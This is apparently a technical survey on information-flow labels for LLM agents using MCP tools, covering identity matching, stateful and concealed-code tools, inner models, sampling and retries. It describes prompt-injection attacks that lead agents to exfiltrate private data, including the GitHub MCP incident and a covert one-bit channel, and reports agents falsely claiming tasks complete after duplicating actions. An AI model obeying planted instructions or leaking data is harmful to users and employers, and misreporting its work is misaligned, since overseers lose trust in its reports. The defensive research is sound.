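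Groups can also contain other groups, so the lookup has to expand them all. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps one label for an agent's whole working history. The system leaves this expansion to resolvers, components that look up group directories and that it has to trust.

A document open to anyone with the link needs different reader sets for reading and writing. When the program reads the document, the label should list only the people it is shared with by name. Most people don't have the link, so a stranger's ability to open the document is a poor reason to let an agent post its contents on a public forum. When the program writes to the document, the policy should assume that anyone might read the new text. The link also needs a label, because sending it to Marco gives him access to the document.

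**Outside guests.** A contractor may have an account with their employer, a guest entry in the company's directory and an ordinary email address. Matching these is hard because no single organisation controls them all. A group called "everyone" may include guests, so a policy that lets internal data go to any colleague has to check each member's status.

A service account, such as a bot in a channel, reads every message and may store or forward what it reads. The people who can see its logs are also recipients, but the channel's member list won't include them. An administrator has to find out where the bot sends data, and until then the policy should treat any channel that contains the bot as public.

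Public data needs no list of names, since everyone may read it. In Liu's model, an anonymous participant stands for any viewer the system can't identify, and only public data includes that participant among its readers. The same subset check then works for known and unknown people. Microsoft's channel policy has no separate branch for text labelled "public". A deployer should add one, or the policy may ask Alex about messages that anyone can read.

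### When membership changes after the check

Suppose Marco joins the channel after the policy fetches the member list but before the server posts the message. He can then read the sales figures, even though the policy's decision was correct for the list it received. Fetching the list as late as possible makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses a related problem, where the call that runs differs from the call that passed the check. A gate ties its approval to the exact action, including the recipient, and to a trusted snapshot of the destination's state, then issues a single-use permission. A hostile document can't change the recipient after approval, and a retry needs a new permission. But the snapshot doesn't stop a chat service from admitting Marco after it is taken. Only the service can close that gap,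 for example by supporting requests that post the message only if the member list hasn't changed.

In a channel with open history, someone who joins a month later can read the message, and no check at the time of sending can prevent that. For confidential text, the policy should therefore account for everyone who can join as well as current members. If any employee can join a channel, the policy should treat everything posted there as readable by the whole company.

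*AuthorityLens* (2026), which lists requirements for common agent tasks, counts a person's removal from a private channel as complete once the service denies them new reads, even though they keep any copies they have already downloaded. Liu's assistant checks membership once for each model call, so a removal takes effect from the next call.

Permissions can also widen after the agent reads a document. If Priya then shares the document with Marco, the label still excludes him, and the agent will refuse to send him a summary. Kravchenko and colleagues' system suggests remedies when it blocks a call, but according to *APPA*, the remedies it can find don't include changes like this. A program can get around this by rereading the document and attaching a new label.

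### The decentralized label model

The reply's label, {Alex}, is a plain reader set, so it shows that Marco may not read the reply but not whose permission is missing. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) proposed a label that keeps this information, and *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) developed the idea further.

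Their label is a set of policies, each with an owner and the readers whom that owner permits. Priya's email has the label {Priya: Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Marco: Alex, Marco}. A reply that draws on both carries both policies:

{Priya: Alex, Priya; Marco: Alex, Marco}

Someone may read the reply only if every policy allows it, so Alex is again the only reader. But the label now shows that only Priya's policy excludes Marco. Each owner can relax only their own policy. If Priya adds Marco to hers, both policies allow him to read the reply, and the agent may send it to him.

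Under Microsoft's channel policy, the agent asks Alex for approval. In the decentralized model, Alex's approval would not be enough, because Priya owns the policy. This is stricter than most office practice, since people often decide for themselves what to forward, and Priya might take hours to answer. A company might still want this rule for unpublished financial results. Whoever gives the approval, it should cover only one message. *APPA* ties each approval to the exact call and leaves the label unchanged, so the agent would have to ask again before sending Marco anything else from Priya's email.

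The model also has an "acts for" relation, which is useful for matching identities. If one principal acts for another, it has all of the other's powers, including the right to read. A group's members each act for the group, so they can read whatever the group can read. Myers and Liskov designed the relation for groups and roles, but it can also link accounts. If Priya's chat account and her directory entry act for each other, they count as the same reader.

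A shared mailbox needs the relation in only one direction. Marco acts for sales@example.com, so he may read anything the mailbox may receive. The mailbox does not act for Marco, so the agent can't send it something that only he may read. A table that lists the mailbox as one of Marco's addresses doesn't record this difference.

A statement that one principal acts for another gives the first principal new powers, so only someone with authority over the second can add it. A stranger who registers `marco` on the code host can't link that account to the real Marco, because only someone with authority over Marco's directory entry can add that link.

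Myers and Liskov apply a similar rule to destinations. If several people can read a printer's output, the printer's label must identify all of them, perhaps through a group. They assume that authentication is reliable and that people rarely withdraw an "acts for" relation. A company using many MCP servers can't rely on either assumption, because each server may check identities differently and channels can lose members every day.

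### Four ways to match identities

A company can use one identity provider for every service, keep a mapping table, look people up through the tools, or settle for coarse levels such as public and private.

| Option | Whom or what the company has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One identity provider | The provider, and every server that reports its IDs | Outsiders and unconnected services |
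| Mapping table | The people who maintain it | Old or wrong entries |
| Lookup through the tools | Every server that answers a lookup | False profile details |
| Coarse levels | Whoever decides which places are public | One private group looks like another |

**One identity provider.** Many services let people log in through a provider that uses OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* identifies a person by an issuer (the provider) and a subject (the provider's identifier for that person) together. It forbids services from using an email address, phone number or username as a unique identifier, because these can change and a provider may give one person's old address to someone else. Microsoft warns developers that ignoring this rule may put users at risk.

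Even if the chat service and the code host use the same provider, they could receive unrelated identifiers for Priya. The OpenID Foundation's standard lets a provider issue pairwise identifiers, which are different for each client, so that services can't combine their records of someone's activity without permission. To match Priya across services, the company would need a provider that issues public identifiers, which are the same for every client.

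A login also identifies only the person who logs in. Priya and Marco never log in to Alex's agent, so the interpreter can identify them only from the data that tools return. If the mail server returns email addresses and the chat server returns its own IDs, a common login for Alex won't help match Priya's and Marco's addresses to their chat IDs.

The company can keep a **mapping table** that records which accounts belong to which employee. Many companies already manage accounts with SCIM, a standard format for user and group records. *SCIM Core Schema* (Hunt, 2015) gives every account an `id`, which the service chooses and never reassigns, and an optional `externalId`, which the customer chooses. If Alex's company stores Priya's directory number, 7002, as her `externalId` in both the chat service and the code host, it doesn't need a separate table because the services hold the mapping.

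The SCIM standard's sample record identifies one employee, Barbara Jensen, by an `id`, an employee number that also serves as her `externalId`, a work address and a home address. The service does not check that each `externalId` is unique, so the company has to avoid giving two people the same one. SCIM can mark a user as "External" and represent nested groups, but Hunt leaves it to each service to decide what a group's members may do, so someone still has to find out whether members of a group called `billing` may read a particular channel.

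With such records, a function that turns account names into principals can be short:

```
def principal(service, account):
    matches = directory.find(service, account)
    if len(matches) == 1:
        return matches[0].id
    return (service, account)      # equal only to itself
```

An account without a single clear match stays separate. For example, a shared mailbox with five users would remain its own principal, so a reply to the mailbox could use mail sent there but not mail sent only to Marco.

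Liu's assistant uses a similar component to match email addresses, workspace accounts and phone numbers. In a test on 10,000 generated conversation histories, no forbidden fact reached the model in 200,000 contexts. Retrieval without reader checks exposed forbidden facts in 82% of contexts. However, Liu assumed correct matching in the test, and lists forged identities and wrong matches among the failures the design does not defend against. The result is good evidence for the reader check, but it doesn't show how often a real mapping table would be wrong.

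If the chat server has a tool that returns a member's email address, the interpreter can use it to match U302 to priya@example.com. This needs no new records, but every server used for such lookups can affect which accounts are treated as Priya's. If the chat service lets members change their email address without confirming it, another member could enter Priya's and become a permitted reader of her mail. It is safer to rely on a server for the membership of its own channels than for its members' identities on other services. Microsoft's policy relies on the server only for channel membership, because its directory supplies the identities.

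**Coarse levels.** Labels that only distinguish public from private, like those from GitHub's server, don't need to name readers. They can stop an agent from copying a private repository into a public issue, which may be the leak a company cares about most. But they can't distinguish Priya's messages from Marco's, because both are private. A rule that lets private data go to any private destination would allow the agent to send Marco the sales figures. A rule that keeps private data in its source would prevent Alex from sharing Priya's summary in a channel where she is the only other member.

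A company can start with coarse levels and look up individuals only when a send depends on them. In *APPA*, the readers of data from an unlabelled tool stay unknown until a call needs them. The system then tries to establish them with a method the company has registered, and refuses the call if it can't. Alex's agent could read and summarise mail without matching any accounts, and would need to know who U303 is only when it tried to post something private in a channel with Marco.

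## What goes wrong when a tool keeps state or has undeclared effects?

The label functions described so far use only the identity of the tool called and the call's arguments with their labels. This works only if the result depends on that call alone, which is true of a unit converter but not of a notes server, where the result can also depend on earlier calls.

Suppose Alex's agent saves a summary of Priya's sales figures with `add_note`. The text's allowed readers are {Alex, Priya}. A week later the agent calls `list_notes`, which takes no arguments. The company's label function marks the result as public, because Alex had previously kept only notes on public documentation there. The agent is now allowed to send the sales figures to Marco, even though nobody attacked the system and the server worked correctly.

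Many ordinary tools keep state in some form:

| Tool | What it keeps | How an earlier call can affect a later result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or task list | Text from earlier calls | It returns the text |
| Web fetcher with a cache | Pages it has fetched | It returns a page fetched with Alex's login to a call made without one |
| Database | Rows that programs have written | A query returns or counts private rows |
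| Search tool with a session history | Earlier queries | It suggests or ranks results using a private query |

State can also hide where untrusted text came from. In Girrens and Wang's extension of their invoice example, the agent saves the attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. If the stored number comes back as the user's own data, a policy that requires a trusted account will accept it.

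The current revision of MCP doesn't solve this problem. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the protocol as stateless, which lets an operator run several copies of a server and send each request to any of them, but the tools behind those copies can still share a database or a cache.

### A test on CaMeL's interpreter

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) calls the assumption behind per-call labels "invocation purity". A call is pure if it sends each destination only data that the destination may see. A tool can break this assumption by carrying data from one call to the next, or by mixing data with different permitted readers within one call.

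They tested the first case on CaMeL's reference interpreter, using its policies for AgentDojo's office tasks. They wrote the programs by hand and used no language model. One program passed the private body of an email to a stateful tool, then called the tool a second time and got a reply containing that text. CaMeL labelled the second reply public because it keeps no record of earlier calls. The `send_email` policy then allowed the text to be sent to an untrusted recipient. When a program tried to send the email body directly, the same policy blocked it.

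The result was the same in CaMeL's normal and strict modes. Strict mode also tracks how branches and loops influence a value, but the untracked dependency here is inside the tool, where the interpreter can't follow the data.

The leak could happen only if the deployer mistakenly listed the tool as free of side effects. Without that entry, CaMeL's default policy denied the first call. CaMeL does not check the list, and the mistake is easy to make, because a translator or summariser seems to change nothing and few people would think of a stored copy of its input as a side effect. The test shows that the leak is possible, but not how often it would happen when an agent uses such tools. Aun and colleagues did not have code for FIDES, so they could not run the same test on it.

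### Concealed code in signed tools

The main experiment in Aun and colleagues' study covers a harder case, in which a tool does its advertised job while hidden code inside it leaks data. Each tool carried a valid digital signature, which proves who published the code but not what the code does. The researchers ran 51 attacks three times each against six levels of protection.

| Protection | Attack runs that disclosed data, out of 153 |
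|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 |
| Signature check and per-call labels | 108 |
| The same, with limits on files and network destinations | 51 |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 |
| A clean copy of the tool for every call, holding all of the call's data | 9 |
| Separate clean copies, each holding only data that its destination may see | 0 |

Labels made little difference because most of these tools sent the data out themselves during the call, which a label on the result can't prevent. In the six runs that account for the difference between the first two rows, the agent forwarded the data and the tool leaked nothing. Limits on destinations stop a tool from contacting an attacker's server, but not from adding stolen data to an allowed request. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which enforces such limits in the operating system, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host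 in every trial, but it missed data that a tool had kept from earlier calls and added to an allowed request.

Starting a new process for every call clears the tool's memory, but a single call can still include data that different parties are allowed to read. Suppose Alex asks a tool to annotate an invoice and gives it a salary sheet for reference. The tool uses an outside text-recognition service that is allowed to see invoices but not salaries. Hidden code in the tool could add the salaries to its request to that service, without any memory of earlier calls.

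The method in the last row of the table, which Aun and colleagues call germline execution, handles the annotation like this:

1. At installation, the runtime starts the tool in a process that loads the code and never receives user data.
2. For each call, the runtime works out which items each destination and each recipient of the result may see. The text-recognition service may see the invoice, and Alex's agent may see both documents.
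3. It makes one copy of the clean process for the service and another for the agent. The service's copy gets the invoice and an empty file in place of the salary sheet.
4. The copies have no network access of their own. A broker, a trusted program outside them, sends the service only the request from the copy made for it.
5. The agent's copy then runs with both documents. If it makes the same request, the broker gives it the recorded reply when the agent may see everything the service may see, and a placeholder otherwise. If the request differs, the broker records the difference, which may be evidence of concealed code.
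6. The runtime destroys each copy when it finishes.

The broker sends every outside request from one copy only, so running the tool twice does not send an email twice.

The runtime decides which copies to make based on the destinations the tool declared, before it reads any contents. The researchers also tried making a copy for a destination only when the tool contacted it. A tool could then leak one bit per call by deciding whether to make contact, and the destination recovered all 64 bits of a secret. It recovered none when the runtime chose the copies in advance.

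Aun and colleagues wrote all 59 tool releases in the experiment by hand, including the 52 with concealed code, so the counts don't estimate how often real servers leak. They also had a language model generate 91 more attacks on a different server, and their method prevented those too. The zero has firmer support than the other figures because the researchers prove that no destination can receive forbidden data, provided certain assumptions hold:

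- The copies can communicate only through the broker.
- The starting process has never held user data.
- The operating system, the broker and the deployer's labels are correct.
- A call's arguments are public, and private content travels separately as labelled items.
- Nobody learns anything from when a request is sent.

The assumption about arguments fits many MCP tools poorly, because they take private text directly as an argument. A client would have to move that text into a labelled item before using the method.

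### Isolating each call

In Aun and colleagues' tests, a call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. Each additional copy added about 56 milliseconds, and a call with three copies was barely faster than a new process. Of the 33 calls in the ordinary workload, 31 needed only one copy.

The researchers also made 780 calls to four official MCP servers without changing the servers' code. The results matched those of the unprotected servers, except for the current time. The median delay rose from 1–18 milliseconds, depending on the tool, to 39–110 milliseconds, which a person waiting for a language model would hardly notice.

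Isolation causes more trouble for tools that keep state between calls. A notes server that keeps its notes in memory would lose them after every call, so its developer has to store them through the runtime, which holds a separate labelled store for each level of access. In one test, a tool saved an item from the personnel department and returned it in a later call that had only public inputs. The result carried the personnel label, and the policy blocked it from being forwarded to a public destination. With labels on stored data switched off, the item reached that destination.

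### Remembering what a tool has received

An interpreter can also leave the tool alone and keep its own record of everything it has sent to each server. In simplified form, and without the policy check:

```
def call(server, tool, args):
    sent = combine(args.label, branch_label())
    memory[server] = combine(memory[server], sent)
    reply = client.call_tool(tool, args.value)
    return with_label(reply, combine(own_label(tool), memory[server]))
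```

The record changes before the call because a server may store its input even if the call fails. With this rule, `list_notes` would return Priya's figures with the readers {Alex, Priya}, so the agent could not send the figures to Marco.

The record can only become stricter, so a busy server soon reaches the worst-case label. Once the agent has also saved Marco's question on the notes server, only Alex can read any later result, even a note about the weather.

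A finer record must distinguish one piece of state from another. According to Model Context Protocol, a server that needs state across calls should now issue a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. An interpreter could keep one label per handle, so that private data in one browser session would not restrict the results of another. Separate labels are safe only if the server keeps the sessions' data separate.

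The record also has to persist after the program ends. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. *MemLineage* instead attaches the label to the stored entry, so it survives from one session to the next. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, keeps results in its own store. The planner sees a description of each result, and a later program that retrieves the value also gets its original label.

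Girrens and Wang tested SPA on a version of AgentDojo in which later requests depend on earlier ones. With label checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases, but the checks also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of this loss came from rules that stop outside data from influencing important actions, because those rules also block legitimate work. Storage mattered less, since later requests still retrieved the result they needed in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% without the checks.

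An interpreter can record only the calls it makes. If Alex types a note into the server's own app, or a colleague's agent writes to the same database, the interpreter has no record of it. The deployer's label for the tool therefore still has to cover any other data the store may contain. Keeping a separate record for each server also doesn't show when data passes between servers. In one of the attacks by Aun and colleagues, one local server left data where another could read it and send it out.

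### Remote servers

A client can't isolate a remote server because the server runs on the operator's machine. The client can't start a clean copy of it, see what it stores or stop it from contacting anyone. Opening a new connection doesn't erase the server's database either.

Aun and colleagues therefore give every reply from a remote tool a worst-case label, as if it contained everything the tool is allowed to receive. A stateful remote tool disclosed two planted secrets to a public destination with ordinary per-call labels, and none with worst-case labels. But worst-case labels also blocked all three public posts from an honest remote tool that handled both public and private data, while per-call labels let it complete two of them.

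A deployer can avoid some of this loss by sending a remote tool only public data. The worst-case label for its replies is then also public, though the text may still be untrusted. The deployer can also connect to the same service twice, with separate accounts for public and private work, if the operator reliably keeps the accounts apart.

### Effects that a tool does not declare

Remembered labels and worst-case labels both protect what a tool returns, but they don't help if the tool does something during the call that the deployer didn't know about. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-malicious `write_file` tool that saves text to a file, as its description says, but also sends usage statistics, including the length of the text, to an outside server. An interpreter would apply the policy for writing a local file and allow a call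 that also sends information over the network.

Adam and colleagues propose analysing the tool's code and listing its effects in a summary for the client. For `write_file`, the summary would show that the text influences a file and a network request. The analysis can't determine which file the tool will write, because the path arrives only with the call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, and the client sends the sandbox its rules with every call. The analysis also checks that the developer has wrapped every operation.

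The researchers built a prototype for servers written in Rust and replayed three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. The prototype allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. A single sandbox around the whole server made mistakes in every session, for example by letting the usage statistics through. The test was small, and the researchers had added the statistics to the server themselves. They expect more false alarms for Python and JavaScript, which many MCP servers use, because code in those languages is harder to analyse.

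If the server is remote, the client also needs proof that the operator is running the analysed code. Special hardware can provide that proof through remote attestation, but only if the operator cooperates.

### Running a program again after an error

Suppose Alex's program emails Marco the launch message and then fails while creating the reminder. The planner repairs the program, and the interpreter runs it again from the top. Marco gets the email twice, even though every label is correct and every policy allows both calls.

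Such systems commonly repair and retry failed programs. The web agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), for example, may revise and retry a failed program up to three times. SPA avoids the problem of retries by having its planner write one program per request and stopping if anything fails, which leaves the user to deal with a half-finished task.

*Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPro, a runtime that uses a log to handle program repairs. Every call in a ToolPro program declares whether it reads or writes. When a write finishes, the runtime logs the tool, arguments and result. If the repaired program makes the same write, the runtime returns the logged result without contacting the service. It repeats reads because they change nothing.

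A capability-tracking interpreter could do the same if it also logs each result's label, but it would need a different fallback. Suppose a new email about the launch arrives before the second run, so `emails[0]` is now a different message. The program would then try to send Marco text that doesn't match the log. In this case, ToolPro stops running the program and lets the model call tools one at a time. In a CaMeL-style system, that fallback would show tool results to the planner, so the interpreter should stop and ask Alex instead.

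The log also works only if reads and writes are classified correctly. The only standard marker for this in MCP is `readOnlyHint`, which may be missing or wrong. If a tool is marked read-only but writes something, the runtime will repeat the write on every retry.

A harder problem arises when a write times out and nobody knows whether it took effect. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on six simulated services reached through MCP. The instructions for each task were to carry out every action exactly once. The table shows how often the six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated an action.

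| What happened to the first request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the model checked | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models usually checked whether the action had happened before retrying. This works when only the reply was lost. If the request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, the model sends a second one, and both take effect.

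Li proves that no amount of checking can keep retries from causing duplicates without a known limit on how long a request may take. Until a late request arrives, it looks exactly like a lost one, so any method that eventually retries lost requests will also retry one that is late enough. Waiting helps when delays are short and predictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a one-hour limit still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

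An idempotency key prevents retries from creating duplicate writes if the service supports it. The client sends the same unique key with a request and all its retries, and the service carries out the request only once. When Li made keys available for every write, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from models that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

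An interpreter can prevent both mistakes by creating a key for each step of the program when that step first runs, and storing it in the log for any retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes a key from the agent, the action, its contents and a rounded time. If a client recomputed that key for each attempt, a retry that crossed into the next time period would get a new key, and two identical payments that the user intended to make in the same period would share one.

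If a service doesn't accept a key, the interpreter should report the write as uncertain and ask a person to check before repeating it. It shouldn't rely on the model to notice a duplicate. Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the episodes where they had repeated an action.

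## What changes when a tool calls a language model of its own?

Some tools send their input to a language model and return its output. The interpreter then has to label text that the model may have based on material that never passed through the interpreter. If the model can also use tools, a malicious instruction in that material can make it call them.

Suppose a third-party MCP server offers a tool called `compare_with_web`. It takes a document and a topic, reads web pages about the topic, and returns a summary comparing them with the document. Alex's agent gives it a sales report from the company's finance folder. The company trusts the report, and only Alex and Priya may read it. An attacker has planted an instruction in one of the web pages. The harm the attacker can do depends on who runs the tool's model and what else that model can do.

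### A model on the server's own account

The server fetches the pages, puts them in a prompt with the report, and uses its own account to send the prompt to a model provider. It then returns the model's answer. The interpreter makes one call and gets one result, as it would with a unit converter. MCP has no standard field for declaring that a tool uses a model.

Both the server's operator and the model provider receive the report. A policy that checks every recipient, like the one in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), therefore needs both names, but only the operator knows which provider the server uses. The search engine may be another recipient. The query reveals little if the server's code searches for the topic Alex gave, but if the model writes the queries after reading the report, it may include unpublished figures even without an attack.

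The planted instruction has limited power if the server's code chooses the pages and does nothing with the answer except return it. The attacker can falsify the summary, for example by making a competitor's sales look lower, but can't make the model contact anyone. The client has to rely on the operator's claim that a remote server works this way.

### A model that the client runs for the server

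MCP's sampling feature lets a server ask the client to run a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a server that summarises retrieved data without having a model of its own. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), Alex's request would go like this:

1. The client calls `compare_with_web` with the report and the topic.
2. The server fetches the pages and replies that it needs input. The reply contains a prompt with the report and the pages in it.
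3. The client asks Alex to approve the prompt, then runs a model on it.
4. The client repeats the original call with the model's answer attached, and the server returns the final result.

The interpreter can see the prompt and the answer, and the company chooses the model provider. The server still receives the report in step 1 and the model's answer in step 4.

A server may also put tool definitions in its request. The client's model then chooses which tools to call, and the server runs them and sends the results back in another prompt. This can repeat many times, and the planted instruction could influence each choice. The client can inspect each call before passing it on, but the server writes the definitions, and they need not match any tool it has listed, so a policy has little information for judging a call. AI SDK's *mcp sampling* describes a library that uses sampling to turn a server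 into an agentic tool in this way.

The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated sampling. The feature still works, but it could be removed as early as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Some older servers already need changes. In the Python library, a tool gets an error if it sends a sampling request the old way over a connection using the new revision, because servers no longer have a channel for starting requests.

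Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, explains that few clients adopted sampling and that it is complex to implement, and recommends that server developers use model providers' own interfaces instead. Van Gent also argues that removing sampling improves security, because attackers can use it for prompt injection and data theft. The benefit is less clear for a capability-tracking interpreter, because a server that switches to its own account with a model provider sends the same prompt where the client can't see it, possibly to a company that Alex's employer has never approved.

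Support among clients is uneven:

- **VS Code** supports sampling with Copilot while the agent is working on a request. According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, the user approves each server.
- **goose, Amp, fast-agent and Postman** also support it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a list that the community maintains.
- **Mistral Vibe and Hermes**, two coding agents, answer sampling requests, as Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, found in their source code. OpenCode's developers have disabled the feature.
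- **Claude Code, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI** appear on the community list without sampling. An unofficial site's test in October 2026, reported in modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients*, confirmed that Claude Code did not declare it.

### An agent behind the tool

Some products publish whole agents as MCP servers. Model Context Protocol lists Langflow and fast-agent among them. If `compare_with_web` is an agent that can open any web address, the attacker can use the planted instruction to tell it to open an address on the attacker's site that ends with the sales figures. The attacker can then read the figures in the site's logs.

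The interpreter processes only the original call and, later, a summary that may look normal. An agent's answer often omits the steps that led to it. In OpenCode, for example, a sub-agent returns only its final text to the agent that started it, as Barbaste and colleagues describe. The agent may also pass the report on to other agents, each of which is another place to attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that agents commonly delegate to sub-agents, which may delegate further.

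The table assumes that a server without an agent only returns the model's answer.

| | Server's own model | Client's model, through sampling | Agent with further tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the interpreter sees | Call and result | Call, prompt, model's answer and result | Call and result |
| Who receives the report | The operator and its model provider | The operator and the client's model provider | The operator, its model provider and anyone the agent's tools can reach |
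| What the planted instruction can change | The summary | The summary | The summary and the agent's actions |

### A safe rule for results and calls

Any text in a model's prompt can influence any part of its answer. A safe label for the result therefore combines the labels of everything that went in:

L(result) = L(arguments) ⊔ L(everything the inner model read)

As before, ⊔ takes the union of the sources and the intersection of the readers. "Everything" includes web pages, files, other tools' results and anything the server has stored from earlier calls.

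Labelling the result from the arguments alone would miss the web pages. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) found a similar gap when tracing an attack on GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes reports from web pages. The researchers used Pysa, a program that follows untrusted data through Python code. Pysa could not identify the function that fetched the page, so it defaulted to copying labels from the call's arguments to its result. The call had no explicit arguments, so the page's text came back unlabelled. After the researchers added two type casts to the code, Pysa traced the text into the final report.

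In Alex's case, the company must first add the operator and its model provider to the report's permitted readers, or the interpreter should refuse the call. If it has done so, the summary's label is:

({finance folder}, {Alex, Priya, operator, provider}) ⊔ ({web}, everyone) = ({finance folder, web}, {Alex, Priya, operator, provider})

The agent may show the summary to Alex or send it to Priya, but it may not post the summary in a channel with Marco. It also may not use a figure or an address from the summary where a policy requires trusted data, even if the figure is a sales total that the model copied correctly from the trusted report.

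Under this rule, most tools that call a model will return untrusted results, because most of them exist to read things for the user. A summary of twenty trusted files and one customer email is untrusted. A translation tool could keep the label of the text it translates, but only if its model reads nothing else and the server keeps nothing between calls. If nobody knows what the model read, the client has to assume that some of it was hostile.

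The secrecy half of the label can also become stricter. Aun and colleagues give replies from remote tools a worst-case label, and the same label applies to replies from a model provider. If a company lets one provider process both sales and personnel files, even a summary of a public page would carry both sets of restrictions, because the summary might include data the provider kept from earlier requests. A company that trusts the provider to keep nothing between requests could relax the label.

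Labels on results can't stop an agent from leaking the report during the call, so the interpreter has to decide before the call whether to allow it. It has to assume that the agent could take any action available to it, using anything it might read. An agent that can open any web address can send data to anyone, so the interpreter should give it only public data. If the agent can also make payments, an instruction on a web page could trigger one. The company should not let that agent run unattended, even if the arguments in the outer call are harmless.

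### What a server could report

A server can report what its model read. Microsoft puts labels in `_meta` partly so that a tool can take account of the external sources it consulted during the call. For `compare_with_web`, a useful report would list the pages the model read, the model provider, any other tools the model used and the labels of the data involved. If the report showed that the tool had read only the company's own website, the client could still treat the summary as trusted, provided that it trusted the server's report.

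It also helps to have more detail about the steps inside a tool call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tracks influence through an agent's history. NeuroTaint treats each retrieval and side effect inside a larger operation separately if it can observe them. If it can observe only the outer call, a policy can give the whole operation a cautious label.

The server could also use a separate model call for each field it returns. A total that a model extracted from the report alone could keep the report's label, but the comparison would be untrusted because its prompt included web pages. Splitting a single model answer into two fields would not justify different labels, because the same hostile page could have influenced both.

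Fixed types limit what an attacker can send back. In *AgentSys* (2026), the main agent specifies the fields and types it will accept before a worker agent reads anything. A hostile page therefore can't add a field, though it can still falsify an expected one. Neither reports nor types can undo an action an agent has already taken.

### When sampling is as safe as a quarantined model

Like a model called by a tool, the interpreter's own quarantined model returns untrusted text when it reads a web page. It is safer because the interpreter builds the prompt and so has the label of every part, the model has no tools, and its answer goes back to the interpreter instead of to a server.

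Before a client can treat a sampling request the same way, several things must be true:

- The model has no tools. A client can ensure this by not declaring support for tools in sampling, since a server must not then send such requests.
- The client adds nothing to the prompt. An old option, `includeContext`, asks for context from one server or all of them, which could carry another server's private data into the answer. The specification lets clients ignore it.
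- Everyone who receives the prompt, including the model provider, may read everything in it.
- The answer carries the combined label of everything the server has received and everything else it may have read.
- The server can do nothing with the answer except return it.

The client can't narrow the label by searching the prompt for text from the report, because the server may have reworded it. Exact matches are unreliable too. *PACE* (2026) points out that comparing bytes would treat unrelated values as the same, and that a value loses its object identity when it's converted to text at the tool boundary.

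The last condition is the hardest to meet. Even without tools in the request, a server can treat the model's answer as a command and carry it out. If the planted instruction makes the model write a web address, the server's code might open it. A company can prevent this on a local server by cutting off its network access before the answer arrives, but it can't do this with a remote one. Asking the user doesn't solve this either, since few people would notice one hostile sentence in several pages of text. Because MCP has also deprecated sampling, a new interpreter should not declare it.

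Alex can get the comparison without sending the report to the third-party server. The planner can give an outside research agent only the topic and leave the rest to the quarantined model:

```
report = read_file("finance/sales-report")
research = research_agent("competitors' published sales")
summary = query_ai_assistant("Compare: " + report.text + research.text, str)
total = query_ai_assistant("Find the total sales: " + report.text, float)
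```

The summary is still untrusted and readable only by Alex and Priya. The total comes from a prompt that contained no web text, so it stays trusted under CaMeL's rule for combining labels. Nikolaou and colleagues instead put all output from a quarantined model in its own class, separate from trusted data, so the total could fail a policy that requires trusted data.

The research agent can still choose each page based on what it has already read, which a fixed program does poorly. But it can still obey the planted instruction. The company should therefore connect it without access to Alex's accounts, so that it has no sales figures to leak.

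## What is lost if labels are tracked outside an interpreter?

Most deployed agents run in a loop instead of writing a program in advance. The model asks for one tool call, the client makes the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the conversation before picking the next call. The model has therefore read every earlier result when it picks a call, and no variables keep the values apart. Developers can still track labels by attaching them to the whole conversation, to the tools, or to values they recognise in a call's arguments. Labels on a conversation or a tool block too much, and recognising values by their text misses some leaks.

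### The GitHub incident

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack that the company's researchers carried out on a test account with a public repository and several private ones. They connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server and filed an issue in the public repository, as any stranger could. The issue asked for a chapter about the project's author, based on the author's other repositories. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

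Ntousakis breaks the attack into four steps:

1. `list_issues` returns the public issues, including the attacker's.
2. `list_repositories` finds the user's other repositories.
3. `get_file_contents` reads the README file in each one, including the private ones.
4. A write call publishes the findings in the public repository.

Invariant Labs' demonstration ended with a pull request that revealed the name of a private repository and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The server had no bug, so GitHub could not solve the problem with a patch. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes the leak to a "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

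A CaMeL-style interpreter would run something like this for the same request:

```
issues = list_issues("pacman")
summary = query_ai_assistant("Summarise: " + text_of(issues), str)
print(summary)
```

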